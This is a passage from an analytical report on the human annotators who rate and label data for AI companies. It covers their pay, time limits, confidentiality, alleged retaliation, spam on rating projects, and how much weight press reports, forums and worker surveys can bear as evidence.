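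Now suppose the chatbot copied the dose from a forum post whose author typed 100 mg by mistake. The sentence again matches its source, so the annotator will catch the error only if she knows the drug or looks for a better source, which she may not have time to do.

She would also struggle to apply the rule about minor mistakes. Anyone can see that a wrong release date for a film is harmless, but to judge whether a wrong dose is minor, she would have to know what the drug does at both doses, and people who know that have little need for the guidelines.

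The two leaked passages don't prove that Google told annotators not to check medical doses. The sentence about rigorous fact checks applied to ratings of helpfulness, while Alba describes the lisinopril example as being about evidence. If different annotators did the two tasks and Google combined the results, an answer with a wrong dose could lose points for its evidence even if someone had rated it helpful. The annotators couldn't tell whether Google did this.

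Google told Bloomberg that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating other things, such as tone and presentation. It also said that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and were only one of its methods for promoting accuracy. But developers can use ratings to choose between two versions of a chatbot, as well as to train a reward model. Even if Google used them only to choose between versions, hurried annotators who preferred confident wrong answers could have led it to release the worse one.

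Ed Stackhouse, who worked for Appen, had made a similar argument in a letter to the US Congress in May 2023. He wrote that the speed of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He also told Bloomberg that an automated system flagged annotators for taking too long. Google disputed this and said that Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Appen did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

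### GlobalLogic and questions outside an annotator's field

Later reports focused on GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary whose annotators worked on Gemini. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reported that there were about 1,400 of them in May 2025. One of them, the former schoolteacher Ricardo Levario, often graded and rewrote answers or drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products.

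In December 2024 the news site TechCrunch obtained internal guidance about which questions GlobalLogic's annotators could skip. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which summarises TechCrunch's report, annotators could previously skip a question if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new guidance read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Annotators now had to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a question if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

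One annotator objected that skipping was supposed to pass the question to "someone better". A hypothetical example supports the objection. Suppose 100 annotators see a medical question with two answers, and the wrong one looks better. Twenty annotators know enough to choose the right answer. Of the other 80, 56 choose the wrong answer because it looks better, and 24 happen to choose the right one. The wrong answer wins by 56 votes to 44. Under the old rule, the 80 would have skipped the question if they recognised the limits of their knowledge, and the right answer would have won by 20 votes to none.

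A client could still get the right result under the new rule if it read the notes and gave those 80 votes less weight. Letting people skip also has a drawback, because they may skip to protect their accuracy scores, as in Teju's case. Google argued in its defence that annotators could usefully judge formatting and style in a field they didn't know. That works if they score style and accuracy separately, but if they give only one overall score, a well-formatted wrong answer can win on style.

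The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google’s AI bot* draws on interviews with half a dozen people who worked at GlobalLogic, several of them academics in the humanities. Allison Harbin, who had a doctorate in English, alleged that Reddit comments and YouTube videos counted as valid sources when she worked there. She also said that people who were not ethicists settled annotators' disagreements about sensitive questions, such as why a racial slur is unacceptable.

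The Monitor's workload figures are harder to interpret. In written testimony co-signed by seven colleagues, one worker described completing close to 1,000 tasks a day, or about 29 seconds per task in an eight-hour day. The anthropologist Mariangela Mihai said that with a team of four she completed 12,000 items in four days, which is about 38 seconds each if four people shared them equally. At Bloomberg's three minutes per task, an annotator would complete only 160 a day. Nobody can read and check a long answer in half a minute, so either these tasks were very small or the annotators barely looked at them. The Monitor doesn't break the figures down by type of task, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

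In September 2025 the Guardian reported on interviews with ten current and former workers, who described time pressure, unfamiliar subjects and changes to the rules on harmful content. Suppose a client tells annotators to reject any answer that repeats a user's insult, and later tells them to accept such answers. An annotator who rejects one in January and accepts it in March has followed the guidelines both times, but anyone who compares the two ratings without knowing about the change will think she is inconsistent. The client can change its rules without causing this confusion if it stores the version of the guidelines with each rating.

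According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic told its content moderators not to ask each other too many questions, but expected them to maintain 97 per cent accuracy. Moderators who misapply a rule are then more likely to learn of the mistake from a lower score than from a colleague.

### Complaints about pay

The same reports contain many complaints about pay. Contractors for Appen and Accenture could earn as little as $14 an hour. GlobalLogic paid generalists at least $16 an hour and "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or doctorate, at least $20 for the same kind of work. People hired through staffing agencies received about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages after the agencies took their cut. One of the Monitor's interviewees, Hayes Hightower Cooper, went 28 days without pay because neither GlobalLogic nor the firm that hired him accepted responsibility for paying him.

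These complaints matter, but they are not evidence of bad ratings. Someone earning $16 an hour may judge an answer as well as someone earning $60. Low pay could still lower quality indirectly, for instance if experienced people leave. One annotator told the Monitor that recruiters were always hiring because the work "burns people out". Finding out whether this affected quality would require comparing ratings with annotators' pay and length of service. By contrast, a three-minute limit on checking a medical claim would be a problem at any wage.

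Google usually responds to complaints about pay and conditions by saying that it isn't the employer. It told Bloomberg that its suppliers decide on pay, hours and the tasks they assign, and told *The Nation*, which published Fraizer's article, that Hitachi was responsible for its workers' conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer and did not respond to the Monitor.

### Labelling toxic text for OpenAI

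Perrigo (2023) investigated Sama's work for OpenAI for *TIME* magazine in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. He interviewed four Sama employees and reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from both companies, including payslips. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of text passages, many of which described violence or sexual abuse in detail. Around three dozen workers labelled them in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

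OpenAI used the labels to train a detector of toxic text. The company confirmed that it had built the detector into ChatGPT and had also used the work to help remove toxic material from training data. The annotators in Nairobi judged whether a passage belonged to a category rather than comparing chatbot answers, so their experience reveals little about how OpenAI collected preferences. If they missed a violent passage, the detector could learn to let similar text through, whereas a mistake in a preference comparison may lead the chatbot to write worse answers.

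Perrigo also describes an annotator who read a story in which a character's consent to sex became ambiguous, and who asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. Hers was probably not the only such passage, and without an answer, other annotators would have had to choose a label with no rule to follow.

On several points, the workers and Sama gave *TIME* different accounts:

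| Subject | Workers' accounts and documents | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare, and in some cases only in groups | Individual and group sessions at any time |

The documents are most useful on pay. Under the contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. It declined to say which jobs paid close to $3.74, the top of its stated range, so the range may include people who did little of the labelling. The legal minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time.

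The disputed number of passages matters more for label quality. Passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. An annotator who labels 70 per shift has almost eight minutes for each, while one who labels 250 has just over two. A 1,000-word passage takes about four minutes to read at ordinary speed, so an annotator with a target of 250 would have had to skim the long ones or save time on the short ones. Part of the workers' pay depended on meeting targets for speed and accuracy. OpenAI said it had not set any productivity targets.

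Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said this was because OpenAI had asked for some illegal categories of images in a separate pilot project. OpenAI called the request a miscommunication. But employees told Perrigo that their managers had attributed the decision to a *TIME* investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook, published that month. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the company would wind down its work for OpenAI. Both reasons may have contributed.

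Most workers on the text project moved to jobs without the $70 monthly bonus for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One employee recalled telling management that the work had been "a way to provide for our families". Press coverage can therefore cost workers income even when it's accurate and sympathetic.

### Meta's glasses and the end of Sama

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content and focus on labelling images and video. That work later included footage for Meta's AI-enabled Ray-Ban glasses. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, working with Kenyan journalists, published Sama employees' accounts of what the footage contained.

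According to International Business Times' *Meta Axes Kenyan Contractors Who Reported Viewing Ray-Ban Meta Sex Footage*, the annotators had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank details. They said that the face-blurring software often failed. Meta replied that users consented to people reviewing some of their recordings and that it had privacy safeguards. Like the OpenAI project, this work was labelling rather than rating answers, but the annotators had again noticed something that users generally didn't know.

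In a later interview for *La cara oculta de la IA de Meta*, an article in the Spanish newspaper Diario de León, a former Sama worker using the name Kamau confirmed that the project had included intimate footage but thought the reports had exaggerated it. He had just lost his job after Meta's withdrawal, so he had no obvious reason to protect either company, though he may have blamed the people who had gone to the press. Without a count of the clips, his impression doesn't refute his colleagues' accounts. Even a few intimate recordings would show that the safeguards had failed, even if most of the footage was mundane.

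Meta paused the work in March and then ended the contract. On 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026) reports that most of them worked on the cancelled project and that Sama had tried to persuade Meta to continue it. Oversight Lab, an organisation that supports the workers, said they had received only six days' notice, according to LiFO's *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*, a Greek report that draws on the Guardian. Sama said it was following Kenyan employment law.

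The two companies disagreed about the reason. Meta said that Sama "did not meet our standards", while Sama said that Meta had never told it that its work was substandard. Sims recounts in *Meta contractor fires 1,100 AI trainers* that employees reported having to sit at work without tasks while Sama tightened security and tried to find out who had talked to the newspapers. Kamau believed that one or more former workers had done so, in which case the search put pressure on people who had not leaked anything.

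Figures are worth tracing to their first source. Sims's article puts the pay of workers on OpenAI's project at less than $2 a day, but Perrigo's original investigation reported less than $2 an hour, for nine-hour shifts.

In April Sama said it would continue data annotation and model evaluation. On 9 November 2026, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the company was winding down and liquidating its assets, according to a letter to its creditors. Former content moderators had already sued over the psychological harm they attributed to their work. Sama's closure may make it harder for outsiders to obtain records that could settle old disputes, such as the one over the number of passages per shift, unless a court case brings them out.

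### Alleged and proven retaliation

Retaliation means that an employer punishes people for speaking out or organising. Annotators made this allegation after each of the following job losses.

| Who lost their jobs | Employer's explanation | Workers' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Six Appen workers, June 2023 | "Business conditions" | Organising, and Stackhouse's letter to Congress |
| Three GlobalLogic workers, early 2025 | No comment | Union activity |
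| More than 200 people who rated Google's AI, August 2025 | For some, a "ramp-down" of the project | Complaints about pay and conditions |
| 1,108 Sama workers, April 2026 | The end of Meta's contract | For some, punishment for revealing what the footage contained |

All of these people lost their jobs, but the reports don't cite a ruling or an admission that the reason was retaliation. Retaliation therefore remains an allegation in every case, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

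The evidence is strongest for GlobalLogic in early 2025. In January, Levario and other union members sent a survey about pay and conditions to all 1,800 of their colleagues through the company's social channels. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned using those channels during working hours. Fraizer reviewed a recording in which a manager encouraged staff to keep chatting about films and pets but called talk about "money and days off" inappropriate for work. US law protects discussion of working conditions where an employer allows other conversation unrelated to work, so the recording is good evidence that the policy was unlawful.

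The reason for Levario's dismissal is harder to establish. The day after that meeting, he complained to Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 the following Monday morning, and the company had dismissed Levario by 1 pm. The timing is suspicious, but GlobalLogic may have decided to dismiss him before he complained. A second organiser, Michael Bailey, recorded a disciplinary meeting with the participants' consent. A leader told him that if he carried on, "we can't be surprised with how things play out". GlobalLogic fired him after a manager found that he had shared the recording in a private union chat. The company could argue that it objected to his sharing the recording and not to the union, but it hasn't given a public explanation.

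Both men complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that rules on such cases. When Fraizer wrote in May 2025, the board had too few members to decide anything, so the lack of a ruling did not mean their cases were weak.

The Appen case ended sooner. The six workers had recently received emails offering bonuses for longer hours, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden lack of work. They complained to the same board and got their jobs back before the end of the month. An employer may reinstate people to avoid a costly case, so the reinstatement wasn't necessarily an admission of guilt.

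There is less evidence of retaliation against the 200 or more people who lost their work in August 2025. Goreja (2025), summarising a report by the magazine *WIRED*, writes that the cuts came without warning and affected GlobalLogic most. Some of those who lost their jobs suspected that they had trained the AI systems that replaced them. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* gives both the official explanation, a "ramp-down", and the workers' view that they lost their jobs for complaining. GlobalLogic had laid off hundreds of people earlier that year, so it may have been cutting staff anyway. To help show whether the company targeted people who complained, researchers could compare them with similar colleagues who didn't.

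At Sama, any retaliation might have come from the client, Meta. Meta never specified which standards Sama had failed to meet. If confidentiality was one of them, the leak would have been the failure, and Meta's explanation and the workers' could both be true. But the jobs were already becoming less secure before the Swedish reports appeared. Kamau said that Sama had told staff their annual contracts would become one- or two-month contracts from the start of 2026, and that many were not renewed from January onwards.

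When a client cancels a contract, annotators who never spoke to a reporter lose their jobs along with those who did. This may discourage future sources more than firing only those who spoke, because it gives annotators a reason to stop each other from talking to reporters.

### Confidentiality and the choice of cases

Documents can prove the wording of a rule or the pay rate in a contract. The leaked Bard guidelines, for example, show that Google told annotators they could skip rigorous fact checks when rating helpfulness, but not how often annotators did so on medical questions or whether they chose wrong answers as a result.

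Non-disclosure agreements make this gap harder to close. To describe a failure, an annotator usually has to reveal the guidelines, the question or the chatbot's answer, which such an agreement is likely to cover. She can describe her pay without revealing any of these, which may be one reason press reports tend to contain more detail about wages than about ratings. GlobalLogic's annotators had instructions to keep their work on Gemini secret, and one said they were not supposed to mention Google on their résumés. Contracts can also limit how annotators pursue disputes. SOMO cites a 2024 investigation by Intercept Brasil, which found that a platform used by Google required workers to waive their right to collective legal action.

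An internal document can also expose the person who passed it on. If only one team received a version of the guidelines, the client can trace the leak to that team. Reporters can reduce the risk by retyping passages and removing dates and project names, but outsiders then have less to check. The Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers do the research themselves, must protect its participants from the same risk.

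Some sources give their names. Richard Mathenge, who had labelled text for ChatGPT, went public in May 2023 as one of 150 African workers who voted to form a content moderators' union, according to Perrigo's profile of him. In July he and three former colleagues petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate outsourcing by technology companies. A named worker's account is easier to check because other people can contradict it and reporters can ask follow-up questions. The dismissals at GlobalLogic did not silence everyone, and union membership there tripled after Levario lost his job.

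Reporters also choose examples that hold a reader's attention, such as a wrong dose of medicine rather than a day of unremarkable ratings. Bloomberg also described a chatbot that answered a word puzzle by repeating "WOKE" dozens of times. Such cases show that something happened but not how often. The Monitor mentioned Gemini's notorious advice to glue cheese to pizza just before its interviews with annotators, but offered no evidence that their ratings contributed to that answer. Its half a dozen interviewees may not be typical either, and finding out would take a survey.

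Press reports can still make later research safer. Bloomberg published the Bard guidelines with its article, so a researcher can show an annotator a rule that is already public and ask how she would apply it to an invented question.

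## Annotators on expert platforms and their online forums

Professionals who train AI models often find the work through online platforms such as Mercor, Micro1, Outlier (owned by Scale AI) and DataAnnotation (owned by Surge AI). These annotators work from home and seldom know one another, so a researcher can't sit beside them as Chandhiramowuli did at the Indian centres. Outsiders learn about the work mainly from interviews, lawsuits and the forums where annotators trade advice.

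### Automated interviews

Applicants usually start with a video interview conducted by software. According to the Istanbul news site Bianet, an avatar with a name such as Zara or Alex asks the questions. The software analyses the technical content of the answers, and also counts "ums" and words per minute and infers how logically someone thinks from the rhythm and pauses of their speech. Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants. On Reddit, people with doctorates who have never received a contract say they see no pattern in who is accepted.

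A low acceptance rate shows that many people applied, but it doesn't measure how well the platform picks judges. Annotators spend their days reading and writing, so they don't need to speak fluently on camera. In a video interview, a careful chemist who pauses before answering could score worse than a confident one. A platform could test whether its interviews pick good judges by comparing interview scores with later accuracy on questions that have known answers.

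### Tasks for specialists

Much of the work is grading. In the essay *I Work in Hollywood*, a television worker describes their first task, which was to read a conversation between a user and a chatbot, grade the chatbot's replies from 1 to 5 against a "bible" of rules, and justify the grade in writing. Some users had asked questions whose answers can't be looked up, such as whether their feelings were justified or whether they were lovable.

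In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reports from leaked documents that OpenAI's contractors read a real user's request and summarise what they think the user wants before rating and criticising several answers. If two contractors prefer different answers, their summaries can show whether they understood the request differently.

Mathematical work is more elaborate. *Training LLMs On My Loved Ones' Data*, by circe, a research engineer at an AI company, describes what a friend called R did for Outlier. R wrote a question with a single final answer, and the model tried to produce reasoning that led to it. R marked and corrected the first wrong step, and the model tried again from there. The model usually needed three or four corrections. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve each question and its answer.

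Outlier advertised $50 an hour, but half of R's tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25 an hour. If both kinds of task took equal time, he averaged $37.50 an hour. He also earned nothing for a question that the model solved quickly. He enjoyed looking for questions that would beat the model, but this rule could also reward questions with wrong answers attached, which look hard because no valid reasoning leads to those answers. The person who wrote such a question may notice the mistake while correcting the model's steps. Otherwise the reviewers have to catch it, and Outlier paid half as much for reviewing. R's story doesn't show how often such questions got through.

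### Timers and empty queues

For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, the journalists Bird and Schepers contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed more than 50. Nearly all of them trained language models for Outlier or its competitors.

Outlier times each task with an on-screen timer. Annotators who need longer than the limit can abandon the task or continue at a lower pay rate. On some projects, those who also run out of overtime get nothing. A US teacher with a doctorate spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one but couldn't find the other before time ran out, and so faced no pay for the task.

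Unpaid training reduces earnings further. John, who lives in Brighton, spent about 36 hours on paid work over three months and 12 hours on training. At his starting rate of $15 an hour, that comes to $11.25 an hour including training, and less if some of the paid hours were overtime.

Outlier describes the work as "a flexible, low-commitment option for earning additional income". Some of its British advertisements disclose that lower rates may apply to onboarding and overtime, but one didn't mention that the lower rate could be zero. The company replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions. In April 2026, according to Bianet, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid queueing time and invasive screen monitoring, though a settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true.

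Outlier's monitoring of its workers is still in dispute. *Emberek százezrei kapnak fizetést azért, hogy a te családi Facebook-fotóid alapján tanítsák* (2026), from the Hungarian site Qubit, summarises the Guardian's interviews with ten Outlier workers, who said a program called Hubstaff took screenshots to check which websites they visited. Euronews's *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) reports that the privacy organisation noyb filed complaints in October 2026 about how Outlier tracks its 900,000 workers.

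Projects can also end suddenly. Deniz, a consultant for the Russian company Yandex, told Bianet that he had worked on a project for two years when he and about 30 teammates learned by email that it was over. circe writes that Mercor dismissed thousands of generalists who earned $21 an hour and offered to take them back at $16.

### A project that tripled its workforce

Bianet's fullest account comes from a freelance communications expert whom it calls Victoria. After her main client's budget shrank and she lost most of her work, she passed an automated interview and joined a project for a leading AI laboratory. The article names neither the laboratory nor the platform. Victoria found the introduction difficult and lonely, but she settled in and liked watching her earnings rise on the screen.

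Soon after Victoria started, the client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task, and annotators who ran over received no pay for that task. The number of people on the project tripled. New tasks disappeared within seconds, and she sat refreshing the page without pay. She had been billing 20 hours a week, but in her last two weeks she billed three hours in total. She left after a little over two months.

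She believed the client wanted enough people waiting that no task would sit idle. Her figures suggest that the extra people were not the only reason her hours fell. If three times as many people had shared the same amount of work equally, her 20 hours a week would have fallen to about 6.7, but she averaged 1.5. Shorter tasks would explain the rest of the drop only if the client had cut the time per task by more than three quarters. Otherwise, the project was probably running out of tasks, or newcomers were claiming them faster.

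Suppose a task consists of writing a rubric and grading two answers, and takes 40 minutes to do properly. The time limit has just dropped from 60 minutes to 30, and the rate is $50 an hour. Under the new rules, an annotator who submits after 30 minutes earns $25, while one who takes the full 40 earns nothing. To get paid, she has to skip ten minutes of work, and she will sensibly skip something a reviewer can't see. A reviewer can see whether the rubric has enough criteria and whether the justification reads well, but not whether she opened the source behind a claim.

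Other shortcuts follow from the same rules:

- She can claim a task first and read the latest change to the guidelines afterwards, because the task will be gone if she reads first.
- She can drop a difficult item in the first few minutes and wait for an easier one.
- She can guess where the rubric is unclear. Victoria said that team leaders rarely answered questions on Slack, and that some had put "No DMs!" on their profiles.
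- She can ask a chatbot to draft the justification, if she is willing to risk her contract.

These shortcuts are inferred from the rules, and Bianet has no data on whether anyone took them. Some annotators may have exceeded the time limit and gone unpaid rather than submit poor work. People on the project also worried that a single badly rated task would end their contract. That fear should discourage visible sloppiness, but it gives no reason to do checks that a reviewer can't see.

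The client may have cut the time limit because it noticed annotators stretching their tasks. When annotators earn by the minute up to a limit, anyone who finishes early earns less. Paying a fixed price per task and letting people take as long as they needed would have been less damaging, although that also rewards speed.

Better evidence that quotas change behaviour comes from a different kind of work at Outlier. Seven of the Guardian's ten interviewees said they routinely browsed social media profiles to collect and label pictures. According to Qubit, they had to meet quotas, and once they had used up the images that were easy to find, they dug further into strangers' personal albums. This shows annotators meeting a target in a way its designers may not have intended, but because these were image tasks, it doesn't show how quotas affect ratings of chatbot answers.

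### Spam on Scale AI's projects for Google

In June 2025 the US business magazine Inc. reported on Bulba Experts, a Scale AI programme that produced training data for Google. Inc. drew on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. As Landymore recounts in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, the documents cover March 2023 to April 2024 and contain complaints about "spam" from the programme's supposed experts, defined as gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by GPT.

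A former queue manager, whose job was to approve annotators' work, said that clients asked for people with certain degrees but that nobody verified the degrees. The manager recalled that another department once "dumped 800 spammers" into the team. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid, and that some who were caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

Scale AI said that Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Its reply and the contractors' accounts can both be true, because the contractors describe what annotators submitted and the company describes what it delivered. Suppose 300 of 1,000 submissions are spam. If reviewers catch 90% of the spam and keep all the honest work, they deliver 730 items, of which 30, or 4%, are spam. If they catch 60%, nearly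 15% of the delivered items are spam. The former manager said there were too few people to track spammers down, which suggests a lower catch rate, but neither side gives a figure. Google could have measured the share of spam in the data it received by having trusted annotators redo a random sample.

The definition of spam also groups cheating with honest mistakes. Someone who pastes in gibberish is cheating, but someone who writes "incorrect information" may just not know the subject well enough, which would be common on a project that doesn't check degrees. Experts also make mistakes when they hurry. Removing cheaters doesn't prevent errors caused by lack of knowledge or haste.

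Scale AI's countermeasures were crude. Memos told staff to refuse or remove annotators from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This shut out honest people there, and cheats could get around it with a VPN. Supervisors were also advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a detector of machine-written text, though the guidelines for OpenAI's contractors later called such software unreliable. Scale AI knew it sometimes punished the wrong people. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, a TechRepublic article relaying a Business Insider investigation, reports that the company's openly accessible spreadsheets marked some annotators as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned".

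An annotator may never learn which group she is in. Outlier deactivated R's account and told him it could not give details of his violation. He may have broken a rule, but neither he nor anyone reading his story can tell whether he did.

### What a forum thread can establish

According to circe, Outlier forbids annotators to talk to each other on its platform, so they meet on Reddit, Facebook and WhatsApp. Their posts are most useful for finding out that something has happened, and when. In 2024 contractors wrote in a Reddit thread that Scale AI had cut them off without warning. Ettinger's *AI firm fires 1,000 contractors* reports both the thread and the company's statement, which confirmed the cut and attributed it to a "shift in business strategy". Together, the two sources establish that the cut happened, but not why.

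Posts also preserve the words annotators use for a problem, which helps a researcher write interview questions that annotators will understand. A thread on how to pass a platform's screening interview can show what applicants think the platform wants, even if they are wrong.

Forums can't show how common a problem is, because nobody can count the readers who have nothing to report. Trends in the number of complaints can also mislead. Suppose complaints about unpaid overruns rise from 40 in March to 120 in April. If the project tripled its workforce in between, as Victoria's did, the share of annotators who complain may not have changed.

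Annotators' identities are hard to check because their accounts are for sale. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in European and US accounts through Facebook and WhatsApp. Some owners hire someone in another, usually poorer, country to do the tasks, and the two split the pay. The owner can then post a genuine screenshot of the earnings, or share payment records, without having judged any answers. Asking the poster to talk through an invented item is a better check.

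The same investigation found that a WhatsApp link in one seller's advertisement also appeared in other profiles and groups, which suggests a single operation behind them. Researchers can spot duplicates by searching for repeated links, pictures and unusual phrases, then count incidents instead of posts. Related internet addresses, which Xu and Malkin looked for, are weaker evidence because relatives who both do data work may share a connection.

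Consent requires more than checking that a thread is public. Anyone can paste a quoted sentence into a search engine and find who wrote it. Bianet printed an applicant's request for interview advice with the username, and described the person's subjects and three languages. The post was harmless, but a platform could probably have identified the applicant from those details. An annotator who described a confidential task could lose her job if she were quoted the same way.

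A researcher should therefore ask before quoting, paraphrase if there is no answer, and leave out project names that only a small team would know. In a closed group, the researcher also needs the moderators' agreement and should tell members who is reading and why. The Capacitor Collective's *Notes Toward a Digital Workers' Inquiry* (2025) objects to academics who "parachute" into a community of workers, take what they learn and publish it behind a paywall. The collective wants researchers to take the workers' side openly. Those who don't want to do that can still share their findings with the forum.

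### Turkopticon and the end of Mechanical Turk

Workers on Mechanical Turk had a more orderly way to record complaints. Irani's *Turkopticon* follows the project of that name from its start as software in 2009 to its later role as a workers' organisation. Workers used it to score the clients who posted tasks from 1 to 5 on communication, generosity of pay, promptness of pay, and fairness in accepting or rejecting work. Others could look up a client before taking a task.

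Fixed questions about named clients let researchers make comparisons. If a client's fairness score falls from 4 to 2 after it changes its rejection rules, a researcher can see when the drop happened and its likely cause, whereas a forum would show only a burst of angry posts. The scores still come from volunteers. They also measure how a client treats people rather than how good its data is, so a client that promptly paid for gibberish, as Scale AI is said to have done, might have scored very well.

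Annotators on expert platforms would struggle to build the same thing. Outlier gives its projects code names such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics, mostly doesn't reveal the client, and forbids annotators to discuss who they think it is. Annotators could rate projects by code name, but only if their non-disclosure agreements allow it. Recording only how long tasks take might be more promising. Savage's laboratory at Northeastern University has built browser extensions that let data workers share these times, circe reports. On Victoria's project, a few hundred of them would have shown whether the new limit was realistic.

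Turkopticon's organisers also met Amazon's staff to pass on complaints and propose solutions. Kauffman, who became an organiser there in 2020, lists these complaints in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026). They include mass rejections of finished work, suspensions by faulty algorithms, and security rules that could ban family members for sharing an internet address.

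Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, after 21 years. It had stopped accepting new customers that summer, and it announced the closure on 25 August in a banner that, by Kauffman's account, only a fraction of workers saw. Amazon sent an email two days later, but most of the workers Kauffman encountered had already heard from one another in groups and forums. Amazon said only that it had assessed its services. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* quotes the Turkopticon organiser Krista Pawloski, who thought Amazon had been spending less on the platform as competitors such as Scale AI and Mercor arrived. She said some people were still working there full time.

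### Thirty annotators in Latin America and ten in China and Australia

Some researchers have recruited for small surveys through annotators' online groups. For *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) surveyed 30 Latin American annotators between May and August 2025. She found them through Mechanical Turk, the survey service Qualtrics, and WhatsApp and Signal groups, and participants passed the survey on to others. Respondents named Remotasks, Outlier, Appen and TELUS among their platforms, but they did not necessarily rate chatbots. Women most often mentioned low pay and the lack of benefits, followed by irregular work. Half of the respondents said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently.

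The survey can't show that this last finding holds for annotators in general, though it would be alarming if it did. Mushro reports that 68.8% of respondents were women and that 71.4% had two or more jobs. Neither percentage is possible if all 30 respondents answered. The first must be 11 out of 16 people, and the second must be 5 out of 7, 10 out of 14, 15 out of 21 or 20 out of 28. Many people evidently skipped questions, so the finding that half often went unpaid may be based on a small number of answers.

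The share of women also depends on how respondents were recruited. Almost everyone who came through Mechanical Turk and Qualtrics was a man, so the women must have come mainly from the messaging groups. Recruiting more people through Mechanical Turk would have produced a mostly male sample. Mushro acknowledges that people willing to discuss their conditions were more likely to reply. She is also affiliated with Sapien AI, an annotation company. She says that poor conditions lead to poor data, but the survey didn't measure anyone's work.

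Fan Yang's *An AI job boom?* (2026) reports early results from ten interviews in China and Australia, with fieldwork continuing. Most of her interviewees drew boxes around objects in images or annotated audio, so their work was more like that of the Chinese annotation centres than like Victoria's. They typically earned 6 Australian dollars a day or less, while specialists in rich countries could earn 400 to 800 an hour for rare tasks. All ten said that they were getting less work as AI improved, and that the remaining tasks were harder and slower.

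Yang writes that Chinese platforms often pay only after the work has been assessed, while US platforms generally pay on submission. But some of the Outlier annotators who were interviewed got nothing for tasks that ran past the time limit. Yang's interviewees couldn't tell whether a person or an AI system had assessed their work, and they had little right to appeal. An annotator in that position can't ask why an answer failed, so she can't learn whether she or the assessor misread the guidelines.

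## Surveys run by workers' organisations in the United States and Kenya

Unions and workers' associations have contacts that a lone researcher in a forum lacks, and annotators may tell these organisations things they would not tell an employer. The organisations also campaign on the conditions they measure, so they have a stake in the results.

In the US, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises people who work for Google's parent company and its suppliers, ran a survey with the non-profit TechEquity between April and July 2025. They published the results that September in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. According to the opening page of the form, titled *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, respondents had to be adults who lived in the US and worked in its tech industry, including for staffing agencies and contractors. They also had to have held a job involving data for AI systems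 in the past six months, such as labelling, rating, evaluating language models or moderating content. Respondents with several employers answered about the one they worked the most hours for.

The two organisations tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks. They received 160 responses and interviewed 15 of the respondents on Zoom for about an hour each.

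Respondents named 28 employers, most often TELUS, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Kirn Gill II, a search quality rater at TELUS, compared the results of two versions of Google's search algorithm. Others rated chatbot answers, checked facts or screened videos. The published percentages don't separate these kinds of work, so the figures for people who give human feedback may be higher or lower. The median wage was $15 an hour. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time.

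### Training and estimated task times

In the most striking result about quality, 87% of respondents "are regularly assigned tasks for which they are not adequately trained", though the detailed answers are less dramatic.

| How often respondents got tasks they lacked training for | Share |
|---|---|
| Several times a day | 20% |
| Several times a week | 26% |
| At least once a month | 37% |
| Never | 13% |

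The 87% is everyone who didn't answer "never". It therefore includes people who meet such a task once a month, which is hardly "regularly" for someone who rates hundreds of items a week. The 46% who meet one every week are a better measure of a routine problem, and that is still a lot of people. (The four rows add up to 96%, and the published results don't explain the rest.)

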